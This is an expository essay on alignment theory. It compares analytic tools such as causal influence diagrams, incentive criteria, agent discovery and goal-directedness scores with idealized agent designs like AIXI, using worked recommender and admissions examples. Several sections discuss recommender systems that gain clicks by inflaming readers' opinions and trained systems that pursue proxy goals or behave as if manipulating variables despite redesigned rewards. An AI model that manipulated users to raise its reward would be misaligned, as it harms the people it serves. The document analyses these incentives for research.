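# Tools for Analysing AI Agents and Designs for Ideal Agents in Alignment Theory

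## Two uses of a formal model of an agent

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of its theory consists of formal models of agents. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions according to some goal. A formal model, or formalism, is a set of mathematical definitions and the theorems they support.

Researchers use some formalisms as analytic tools to predict or diagnose a system's behaviour, regardless of who built it or how it works inside. Two examples are causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent's decision can affect, and the four Goodhart categories, which classify the ways a measurable target can diverge from the goal behind it. Other formalisms are idealized agent designs, which specify how an ideal agent would form beliefs or choose, often with no limit on computation. One example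 is AIXI, a mathematical agent that gives some weight to every computable environment it might be in. Another is functional decision theory, a rule for choosing when other parties can predict the choice.

### A system that picks posts

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests and attract clicks, but they don't want it to show polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. A small version with made-up numbers is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary.

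On each visit, a site's system puts either a political or an apolitical post at the top of the page. Its only input is whether it is morning or evening, and 60% of visits come in the morning. In the morning, the reader clicks an apolitical post with probability 0.5 and a political post with probability 0.3. In the evening, the probabilities are 0.4 for an apolitical post and 0.6 for a political one.

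A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. This example has four, leaving out randomised policies, which gain nothing here. Utility is a number that scores an outcome by the goal in the model, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Expected utility is the average of that score, weighted by probability. For the policy "apolitical in the morning, political in the evening" it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. No other policy does better, so this one is optimal. The regret of a policy π is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available, or max E[U] − E<sub>π</sub>[U], where E<sub>π</sub>[U] is the expected utility of π and the maximum runs over all policies. Always showing apolitical posts has an expected utility of 0.46 and so a regret of 0.08.

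Suppose a political post also hardens the reader's opinions with probability 0.5, and a reader with hardened opinions clicks one extra post later in the week. This adds 0.5 to the expected utility of each political post if utility counts the extra click, but changes nothing if utility counts only the first click.

| Policy (morning / evening) | First click only | Regret | First click plus extra click | Regret |
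|---|---|---|---|---|
| apolitical / apolitical | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| apolitical / political | 0.54 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| political / apolitical | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| political / political | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0 |

Under the longer count the optimal policy shows political posts even in the morning, when readers like them less.

Two people might use this model for different purposes. One, perhaps an analyst at a regulator, asks what such a system will tend to influence. She needs to know what the developers train it to increase and what a post can change, but she doesn't need the code. If the developers count only first clicks, the best policy hardens opinions on 20% of visits (0.4 × 0.5), but this is a side effect, because the policy would be the same if opinions could not change. If they count clicks over the whole week, the share rises to 50%, and hardening opinions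 becomes part of how the policy earns its score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) says that this kind of reasoning requires no implementation details, only the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, and adds that the predictions are imperfect.

The other person has no particular feed in mind and asks how an ideal recommender would choose, so logs from an existing feed could not refute an answer. The table is not enough for him because it takes the probabilities as given. An ideal recommender that meets an unfamiliar reader needs a way to form its beliefs, and it must decide how many clicks to give up now to learn the reader's tastes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from the simplest model of choice, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest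 reward. They consider AIXI a good theory of an agent that stands outside its world, as a player stands outside a video game, and then look for a theory of an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive

Decision theorists studying human choice encountered this division long before alignment researchers did. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988) added a third category, prescriptive analysis, to the usual contrast between how people decide and how they ought to decide. A descriptive model describes how people choose and is judged by how well it fits observed choices. A normative model describes how an idealized, fully rational person would choose and is judged by whether it gives an acceptable picture of rationality. Prescriptive analysis offers advice to actual people, with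 their limited attention and their anxieties, and is judged by whether it helps them choose better.

One of their examples concerns two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. For treatment B the numbers are 100, 79 and 26. Some subjects were shown these figures as survival rates and others as death rates. Of the first group, 37% preferred B, compared with 61% of the second. A descriptive theory has to predict this difference. Under the usual normative theory there should be no difference, since both groups had the same information. A doctor has to present the figures to the patient in some form, and presenting both is not neutral, because subjects who saw both chose much as the death-rate group had.

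Bell and colleagues conclude that an argument against a normative model need not count against a descriptive one, or the reverse. The same applies to AI if "descriptive" means what a system does, "normative" means what an ideal reasoner would do, and "prescriptive" means what a builder should do in practice. A builder who reads the table and dislikes what the weekly count rewards might train on first clicks alone. That would be a prescriptive use of the model, but only a partial remedy, because the side effect on one visit in five would remain.

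However, people often use normative models descriptively. Economists model buyers and sellers as maximizers of expected utility, although they know that hardly anyone calculates that way. Bell and colleagues report the defence that if behaviour strayed too far from the model, a few people would profit from the error, and learning would bring the economy back towards the prediction. Incentive analysis of AI relies on a similar argument, with training in place of the market. Influence diagrams traditionally helped decision-makers make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues say they "invert the perspective" and use the diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimize an objective.

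How good the substitute is depends on the training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shapes what networks learn, draws on a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simpler, less accurate model is sometimes preferred to an accurate but more complex one. In the example, a network that ignored the time of day and always showed apolitical posts would be simpler than the optimal policy and get only 0.08 fewer clicks per visit. If training produced this network, an analyst who assumed it was optimal would predict the wrong posts for the evening.

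### Which gives way, the model or the system?

Optimal policies appear in both kinds of work, so the mathematics alone does not show how a model is being used. A better first test is what people do when the system's behaviour differs from the model's. Suppose the model based on the weekly count predicts political posts at all hours, but the logs show apolitical posts every morning. The analyst at the regulator revises her model, since the developers may count only first clicks, or training may never have found the better policy. An engineer who uses the same model as a standard for the feed keeps the model unchanged, notes a regret of 0.18 and retrains the system.

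Bell and colleagues pose the same choice for human subjects, whether to change the model or the people. They half-jokingly side with the model when people misjudge probabilities, writing "we theorists are not going to change, let the subjects shape up!" They are much less sure about preferences, because a choice that looks inconsistent may show that the analyst left out something the person cares about.

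The test is crude, since theorists also revise normative models, though in response to arguments rather than records of behaviour. For example, most theorists will reject a theory that recommends one lottery when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. If a person picks the worse lottery, psychologists have a choice to explain, but theorists have no reason to revise a normative theory that recommends the better one. The use of a formalism can also change over time, when builders turn an analyst's finding into a requirement.

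### Theory before the systems

Alignment theory leaned towards ideal agents at first because theorists had no capable system to observe, but could still ask what good reasoning would require of any system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant's nonprofit employer, set out a programme of such work in the mid-2010s. MIRI wrote on its agenda page that little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work, so research should go into basic concepts and theory likely to be useful later. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2017) granted that such systems might be decades away but thought it prudent to start early because the technical problems looked hard. Under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", they listed topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, which is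 uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out.

The systems that did arrive came from a different process. Engineers choose a score, a body of data and a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An algorithm then changes the parameters step by step to improve the score, so nobody writes the policy down. The feed of the social network X is close to the example. According to X's documentation, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's rank depends on a weighted combination of those predictions. The engineers removed "every single hand-engineered feature". PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, dates the code's release to January 20, 2026. On this description, the score measures engagement with the post itself, so it is closer to the first-click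 column than to the weekly one. But if the company tuned the weights to bring users back over the following weeks, the score would partly reflect the longer count.

MIRI responded to the change early, announcing in July 2016 that about half of its research time would go to a new agenda on learning systems (*New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*). The most ambitious hope for ideal-agent theory was that people would understand agency well enough to build a safe system by hand, but machine learning was advancing too fast for this slow approach. In the LessWrong post *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, mattmacdermott (2023) judged that this hope had "fallen by the wayside".

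DragonGod, a commenter under that post, went further and said that theory developed without data will mostly fail to describe reality. This objection doesn't apply to a normative theory because, as Bell and colleagues argue, such a theory doesn't claim to describe reality. It does apply to anyone who hoped to use the ideal theory to make predictions about trained networks or to find a method for building them, including several alignment theorists.

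### The survival claim

The survival claim is that analytic tools have lasted while idealized agent designs have not, because the tools rest on weaker assumptions about future AI systems. One assumption is weaker than another if every system that satisfies the stronger one also satisfies the weaker one, and some systems satisfy only the weaker one. For example, "the policy has a regret of at most 0.1" is weaker than "the policy is optimal". In the first-click model, two policies have a regret of at most 0.1, and only one of them is optimal.

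Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, observe that each added assumption weakens a plan for making AI safe, because all of them must hold. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, an earlier forum post, traces the difference between designing ideal agents and describing existing ones to what each kind of theorist wants. A designer needs one system with the strongest possible properties and can ignore systems that lack them. Someone who describes existing agents wants results that hold for as many of them as possible, and will accept weak ones. The post's example is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It was a major step for design, but it is of very little use for understanding bacteria or cats.

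But Rice and Manheim also give a reason to expect the opposite result. They point out that building a safe agent requires a theory under which there is some system that people can understand and predict, while predicting whatever agents other people build requires a theory that works for all systems, which is much harder. If that is right, the analytic tools were meant for the harder task and should have failed first. mattmacdermott doubts that the two tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. He says that writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, and that a person could attempt the summary without knowing the rules.

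His reply looks right for the tools that researchers use. Requiring a tool to work "for all" systems is less demanding than it sounds, because the tool only has to predict a little about each one. The analyst at the regulator wants her method to work on any feed, but she uses it only to find out whether the feed gains by changing opinions, not to forecast every post.

Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as lasting. From here on, a formalism has lasted if researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use it to derive new results, design training or interpret experiments. A mention in a paper's introduction or a place on a university syllabus does not count. Because new theorems count, an idealized design can last even if no trained network behaves like it. A standard based only on experiments would rule out such designs in advance. However, use depends partly on what researchers choose to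 work on. A sound theory with only a few specialists can go unused when they turn to something else, as MIRI's researchers did with about half of their time in 2016.

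## How causal diagrams show what an agent has reason to influence

In the feed example, the analyst distinguished a side effect from a means by asking whether the best policy would be different if readers' opinions could not change. Causal influence diagrams turn this question into a definition, and often let her answer it by following arrows, without knowing any of the probabilities.

### From a causal model to an influence diagram

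The diagrams are based on structural causal models. In these models, each variable of interest has a function that computes its value from its causes and its own background variable, which represents everything the modeller leaves out. The background variables are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. No chain of causes may loop back on itself, and the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others.

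A simpler recommender than the one in the first section can show this. A site shows each reader a neutral or a polarising post, and the reader then either clicks on something during the visit or leaves without clicking. All readers arrive calm. A polarising post inflames a reader with probability 0.6, and a neutral post inflames nobody. Calm readers click with probability 0.3 and inflamed readers with probability 0.5.

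We can write this as a structural model by giving each reader two ten-sided dice. The opinion die is the background variable for opinion, O. The reader becomes inflamed if the post is polarising and this die shows 6 or less. The click die is the background variable for the click, U. A calm reader clicks if this die shows 3 or less, and an inflamed reader clicks if it shows 5 or less.

An intervention, written do(O = calm), replaces the function for opinion with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Opinion no longer depends on the post, but clicks still depend on opinion, so 30% of readers click regardless of which post the site shows. Observing that a reader is calm, unlike intervening to make her calm, gives evidence about which post she saw.

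To model a choice, the modeller marks some variables as decisions and some as utilities, and treats the rest as chance events. Carey and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. A decision has no function until somebody supplies a policy, and adding one turns the model back into an ordinary causal model. The model's graph is called a causal influence diagram. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it chooses, and all other arrows show what may affect what. In the recommender example, arrows run from post to opinion, from opinion to click, and from post directly to click, since a post may have some appeal of its own. The reader's original opinions also affect her later ones, and the system has a model of those original opinions when it picks the post.

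The graph contains no numbers, so many models can share one graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the graph from the full model. A graph "admits" an incentive when at least one choice of functions and probabilities for it produces that incentive. For example, if polarising posts inflamed nobody, the recommender's graph could stay the same, but the system would gain nothing by influencing opinion. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive or show that one is possible, but it can't show that the incentive is present.

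The 2021 paper *Agent Incentives* gives a graphical criterion for each of four concepts, for agents that make a single decision. Each criterion is sound, meaning that no model has the incentive if its graph fails the criterion, and complete, meaning that for every graph that passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

### What an agent can use, and what it responds to

The value of information of a variable is how much observing it raises the highest expected utility an agent can achieve. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives the example of a player who earns 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the player's highest expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so its value of information is 0.5.

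The graphical criterion uses d-separation, a standard method for checking whether one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. It traces every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable B blocks a path at a chain, A → B → C, or at a fork, A ← B → C. Where two arrows meet, A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless B or one of its effects is known. For example, burglaries and earthquakes may be unrelated, but once an alarm that either could trigger has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise. For a variable X that is not an effect of the decision, a graph admits positive value of information if and only if X is d-connected to a utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

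Carey applies this to a university that wants to predict applicants' grades accurately. In his hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and that quality affects her grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's inputs are the student's high school and gender.

Gender is connected to accuracy only through the prediction, which the test treats as known, so observing gender has no value. Observing the school has value, because a path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Observing race, which the predictor doesn't see, would add nothing, because the school blocks the path from race to accuracy.

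However, race can still shape the predictions. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision for some values of the background variables. A graph admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after removing the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the value-of-information test. Here the test removes the arrow from gender but leaves the path race → school → prediction, so race can have a response incentive even though it has no value of information. The quality of education has value of information, because knowing it would improve the predictions, but no response incentive, because the predictor has no way to respond to it.

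In an invented example of what this means for fairness, applicants are split evenly between two racial groups. School A takes 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, and school B takes the rest. At A, 80% of students later earn a high grade, compared with 40% at B. The most accurate predictor forecasts a high grade for everyone from A and a low grade for everyone from B, and is right 70% of the time.

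A policy π is counterfactually fair towards an attribute if changing the attribute, and whatever follows from it, would leave the person's chance of each decision the same. In symbols,

P<sub>π</sub>(D<sub>a′</sub> = d | pa<sub>D</sub>, a) = P<sub>π</sub>(D = d | pa<sub>D</sub>, a),

where D is the decision, a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is an alternative and pa<sub>D</sub> is what the agent observed. To compute the left side, let the background variable for schooling be a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Members of the first group attend A unless they draw a 4, and members of the second attend A only if they draw a 1. A first-group student at A must have drawn 1, 2 or 3. Had she belonged to the second group, she would have attended A only with a 1, so her chance of a high prediction would have been one third instead of 1.

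The predictor is unfair towards race, and so is any equally accurate predictor. Carey proves that, in general, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair towards an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. A predictor could also be unfair towards gender, since gender is one of its inputs, but this would not make it more accurate. If the university removed school from the inputs, the best remaining policy would be to predict a high grade for everyone, which is fair in this sense but correct only 60% of the time.

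Not everyone would call the original predictor unfair. Carey and colleagues report the criticism that counterfactual fairness is too strict when an attribute affects the prediction through a reasonable intermediate variable, and some people would count a school as one. In other cases, designers want a response incentive, for instance on a shutdown command.

### Influence that the decision can deliver

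The value of control of a variable is how much the agent's highest expected utility would rise if the agent could set the variable by any rule it liked. For the unseen coin it is again 0.5, since a player who controls the coin can make it land heads every time and guess heads. A graph admits positive value of control if a directed path still runs from the variable to a utility after useless observations are deleted as before.

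This includes many things the agent cannot bring about. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause one. The instrumental control incentive covers only the influence the agent can exert through its own decision.

In the recommender example, the site's best policy is to show the polarising post, which gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 expected clicks per reader, against 0.30 for the neutral post. If readers saw the polarising post but held the opinions they would have had after the neutral one, they would all be calm, and expected clicks would fall to 0.30. If they saw the neutral post but held the opinions they would have had after the polarising one, expected clicks would stay at 0.42. The whole gain of 0.12 therefore comes from the polarising post's effect on readers' opinions.

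Write O<sub>d</sub> for the opinion a reader would have if the site showed post d. Then U<sub>O<sub>d</sub></sub> is her click if opinion is set to that value and everything else stays as it was. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value imposed on opinion is itself the answer to a "what if" question about the post. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some alternative decision d and some set of observations pa<sub>D</sub> that can occur for which

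E<sub>π\*</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa<sub>D</sub>] ≠ E<sub>π\*</sub>[U | pa<sub>D</sub>].

The left side here is 0.30 and the right side is 0.42. The difference comes from readers who roll 6 or less for opinion and 4 or 5 for the click. They become inflamed and click, but would not have clicked if calm. They make up 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of readers.

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes the same construction as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to influence X.

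A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so giving X the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. If there is such a path, the following model has the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

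The definition uses "≠" rather than "<", so an incentive exists whether changing the variable would raise or lower the agent's expected utility. Suppose inflamed readers clicked with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. The neutral post would then be the site's best choice, with a click probability of 0.30. If readers saw that post but held the opinions the polarising post would have given them, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Opinion therefore still has an instrumental control incentive, even though the best policy leaves everyone calm. An analyst cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the site gains by inflaming readers or by keeping them calm.

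| Concept | Present for X when | Graph admits it when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | the highest E[U] is greater with X observed than without | X is d-connected to a utility the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive | under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changes the decision | a directed path runs from X to the decision, after deleting useless observations |
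| Value of control | the highest E[U] is greater if the agent can also set X | a directed path runs from X to a utility, after deleting useless observations |
| Instrumental control incentive | under every optimal policy, E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>] ≠ E[U] for some decision d and some observations | a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

### Taking opinion out of the reward

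The incentive to influence the reader's opinion depends on two links, from post to opinion and from opinion to reward. Carey and colleagues see little hope of breaking the first link, so they change the reward. Their redesigned system is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a model of the reader's original opinions, instead of her actual clicks. No arrow then runs from her opinion after the post to the reward, so the incentive disappears whatever numbers are chosen. In the example, all readers arrive calm, so both posts now score 0.30 and the system gains nothing by inflaming people.

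But the new reward doesn't penalise inflaming readers either. With a tie at 0.30, showing everyone the polarising post is still an optimal policy. If the post were slightly more appealing to calm readers, so that they clicked with probability 0.31, showing it to everyone would be the only optimal policy, and 60% of readers would end up inflamed as a side effect. Carey's thesis adds a fifth concept, the impact incentive, which covers side effects of optimal behaviour as well as influence that serves the agent's utility.

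The predictions are also hard to get right. A predictor fitted to the site's ordinary logs would learn 0.42 for the polarising post, because many readers in those logs were inflamed when they clicked. This would put the effect of opinion back into the reward. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. The thesis instead proposes rewarding the clicks a reader would have made after seeing inert content that left her preferences unchanged. This quantity is a nested counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly. Carey cites work that infers it from gradual shifts in behaviour, but only under further assumptions.

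Gorman raises a sharper objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post written with Stuart Armstrong. In their example, a game company wants new players to buy expensive weapons. Its system can match a newcomer with a stronger opponent who carries either a plain sword or a showy mace that is no better but costs more. Losing to the mace makes the newcomer overrate maces and also teaches him how to use one. Suppose the company rewards the system for the purchases he would have made with his original ranking of the weapons. The system then has to predict the purchases of a player who has learned to use a mace but doesn't overrate it, and its data contain no such player. The data fit a model in which ranking drives purchases and a model in which skill does equally well. If the system learns the skill model, it will keep matching newcomers with opponents who carry maces, as it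 would if rewarded for actual purchases.

A co-author of the redesign replied, agreeing that an agent may still influence a variable without having a control incentive, and said the concept had been renamed "instrumental control incentive" to separate it from control as a side effect. The critics answered that the danger went beyond side effects, since the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable. They seem right about this. In the graph, the new reward does not depend on the changed opinion, but the system is trained on an estimate of that reward, and the estimate can use some other variable as a stand-in. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice when variables act as proxies for one another.

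### Where the diagrams run out

Even when the estimate is accurate, the graphical criteria give only a yes-or-no answer. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. If inflaming a reader raised her chance of clicking only from 0.3 to 0.301, the graph would be the same as in the example. Computing the difference, which is 0.12 in the recommender example, requires probabilities that the graph does not contain.

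She also has to know the graph. Suppose opinion had no effect on clicks, and polarising posts attracted 42% of readers by their own appeal. Records of posts and clicks would be the same as in the original model, but opinion would have no instrumental control incentive. To tell the two cases apart, she needs causal knowledge about readers, perhaps from an experiment.

Causal relations that change are harder still, because a diagram assumes that the rest of the world keeps responding in the same way while the analyst varies one part of it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that other agents adapt, so extra information can leave an agent worse off if an adversary knows the agent has it and becomes more cautious. For an agent with several decisions, they describe two workarounds: holding all but one decision fixed, or treating the whole policy as a single decision. The first ignores adaptation,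 and the second works only for a single agent and no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

One of their examples is a common design in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" scores them by predicting the reward they will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so no path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to its utility, and the single-agent criterion rules out an incentive to control that state. Yet the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the rewards that follow. The same could happen with a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If the site regularly refits the predictor to readers' actual clicks, the predicted score for the polarising post will climb from 0.30 towards 0.42, although the diagram for any single visit still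 has no path through opinion. Everitt, Fox and colleagues therefore apply the single-decision criterion only when nothing else adapts to the change under study.

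## What causal incentive analysis assumes about the agent

A causal influence diagram describes an agent's surroundings. An analyst who wants to predict what the agent will do in them also has to assume something about the agent, most obviously that it follows an optimal policy. All four of Everitt and colleagues' definitions rely on optimality, but one of their results holds without it.

### Where optimality enters

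Value of information and value of control compare the highest expected utility an agent could reach with and without the extra information or control. A real system may gain less, or nothing, if it uses it badly. For response incentives and instrumental control incentives, the condition must hold under every optimal policy. This requirement excludes incidental behaviour, because if one optimal policy responds to a variable and another ignores it, the agent has no reason to respond.

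The proof that a graph rules out an instrumental control incentive assumes that the graph is correct, but not that the agent is optimal. Everitt and colleagues show that if no directed path runs from the decision through a variable X to the utility, then no policy, optimal or not, can gain utility through X. For example, a recommender that is half-trained or picks posts at random cannot gain clicks through a variable that lies on no such path.

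The corresponding result for response incentives is weaker. If the graph admits no response incentive on X, Everitt and colleagues show only that at least one optimal policy ignores X. In the university example, the graph admits no response incentive on gender. But suppose the university also takes applicants from a school C, where exactly half of the students later earn a high grade. A predictor could forecast high grades for the women from C and low grades for the men without losing accuracy. This policy is optimal even though it treats applicants differently by gender.

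Imperfect training can have the same effect even without a tie. In the original version with two schools, 40% of students at school B earn a high grade, men and women alike, so the best policy predicts a low grade for all of them. Suppose the training records cover only ten women and ten men from B, and six of the women and four of the men earned a high grade. Six or more of ten women would earn one by chance about one time in six. A predictor that fits these records closely will use gender and forecast high grades for women from B. If half of B's applicants are women, its overall accuracy will be 65%, compared with 70% for the best policy. An analyst who finds no response incentive therefore learns that the university could drop gender without losing accuracy, but she has to test the predictor to find out whether it uses gender.

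When a path does exist, the analyst can predict that a system will use it only by assuming that training found a good, though not necessarily perfect, policy. In the recommender example, inflaming readers raises expected clicks from 0.30 to 0.42, but a site that shows everyone the neutral post forgoes that gain. If the system shows the polarising post to a share p of readers, its regret is 0.12 × (1 − p). A regret of at most 0.03 therefore means that p is at least 0.75 and that at least 45% of readers end up inflamed.

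This weaker assumption is enough only because the example specifies numbers. If inflamed readers clicked with probability 0.301 instead of 0.5, the whole gain would be 0.0006, so any policy would have a regret of at most 0.03.

### What the modeller supplies

The modeller also chooses which variable is the decision and assumes that the utility node represents what the trained system pursues. Everitt and colleagues note that causal relationships often follow from the design of the agent and its objective, so an analyst can draw much of the graph from the developer's documents. But those documents describe the training objective, and the trained system may have learned to pursue something else.

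Suppose every polarising post in the recommender's training data was a video and every neutral post was text. A system that learned to prefer videos would make the same choices as one that learned to seek clicks, and would get the same score in training. If the recommender later has to choose between neutral videos and polarising text, the system that prefers videos will pick the neutral videos and get 0.30 expected clicks, where the analyst predicted a policy that gets 0.42.

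Imitation causes a different problem. Suppose the site trains its system to copy a human editor, who shows polarising posts to 80% of readers because they bring clicks. The copy inflames 48% of readers. If the analyst makes clicks the utility, she will expect the system to stop favouring polarising posts once they no longer bring clicks, but the copy will keep showing them as before. If she makes agreement with the editor the utility, the graph has no path through the reader's opinion, and she will correctly find no instrumental control incentive. Yet the system still inflames readers, as the editor did to get clicks. This problem arises in practice with language models. Developers first train them to predict text that people wrote and then train them further on other objectives, so no single utility node is the obvious choice.

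### Finding the agent by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to replace the modeller's judgement with experiments. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

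The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

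Kenton and colleagues give every variable a "mechanism", the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mouse's policy is the mechanism of its decision, and the slip probability is the mechanism of its position. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adapt, and records which other mechanisms change. A variable V counts as a decision, and W as one of its utilities, if two things hold:

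- V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W's effects on everything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has cut V's own effects.

The cheese passes both tests. The mouse's position fails the first, so it is only a means of getting the cheese. The mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice is if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

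The same method would show that clicks are not the utility of the recommender that copies the editor. If the experimenter retrained both recommenders for readers who are put off by polarising posts, the click-trained system would switch to neutral posts, but the copy would not as long as the editor's recorded choices stayed the same.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility in every decision context, including those the experimenter has altered. This is more demanding than assuming that the agent is optimal only in the original environment. They also list looser conditions under which the method will still find a decision but may also report decisions that aren't there.

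The result also depends on which system the experimenter tests. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems that learn from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy, whose parameters no longer change, generally does not. In the video-seeking recommender, for example, training responds to clicks, even though the finished product goes on choosing videos. A language model may be a partial exception, because it can change its behaviour when its prompt describes a change in the world.

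### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

To turn a goal into predictions, they take each level of expected utility that some policy could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. The resulting set of model policies runs from very poor to perfect pursuit of the goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the best of these model policies predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does:

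MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>D</sub> (log π′(D | pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>))].

Here π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the model policies for utility U, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options at decision D.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

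A mouse that always avoids the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. As with instrumental control incentives, a utility that the decision cannot affect gives a score of zero for any policy.

The analyst doesn't have to know the agent's goal. She can choose a target variable, such as a reader's opinion, and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of that variable. But this measure can't distinguish a means from a side effect. If polarising posts draw clicks only through their own appeal but also inflame readers, a system that always shows them scores 0.69 for opinion, because the hypothesis that it wants readers inflamed predicts every choice it makes. Yet there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

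MacDermott and colleagues discuss a related limit. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it is measured, so a goal that merely accompanied the true one, as video accompanied polarisation, can score just as well until the situations change. In one of their small tests, a grid world of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as they made a policy more random. They also warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would tell an analyst little.

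### Does the goal belong to the system or the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score such as MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their technical counterexamples, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, so random movement is as good as any other, and they ask whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole. This is a weak objection to MEG, because if both moves bring the same utility, the only model policy is uniform guessing, and every mouse scores zero.

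The question of how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one grid is consistent with all three. If two mice watch each other while they choose, a measure built for one agent in a passive environment leaves out how each mouse's choice depends on the other's.

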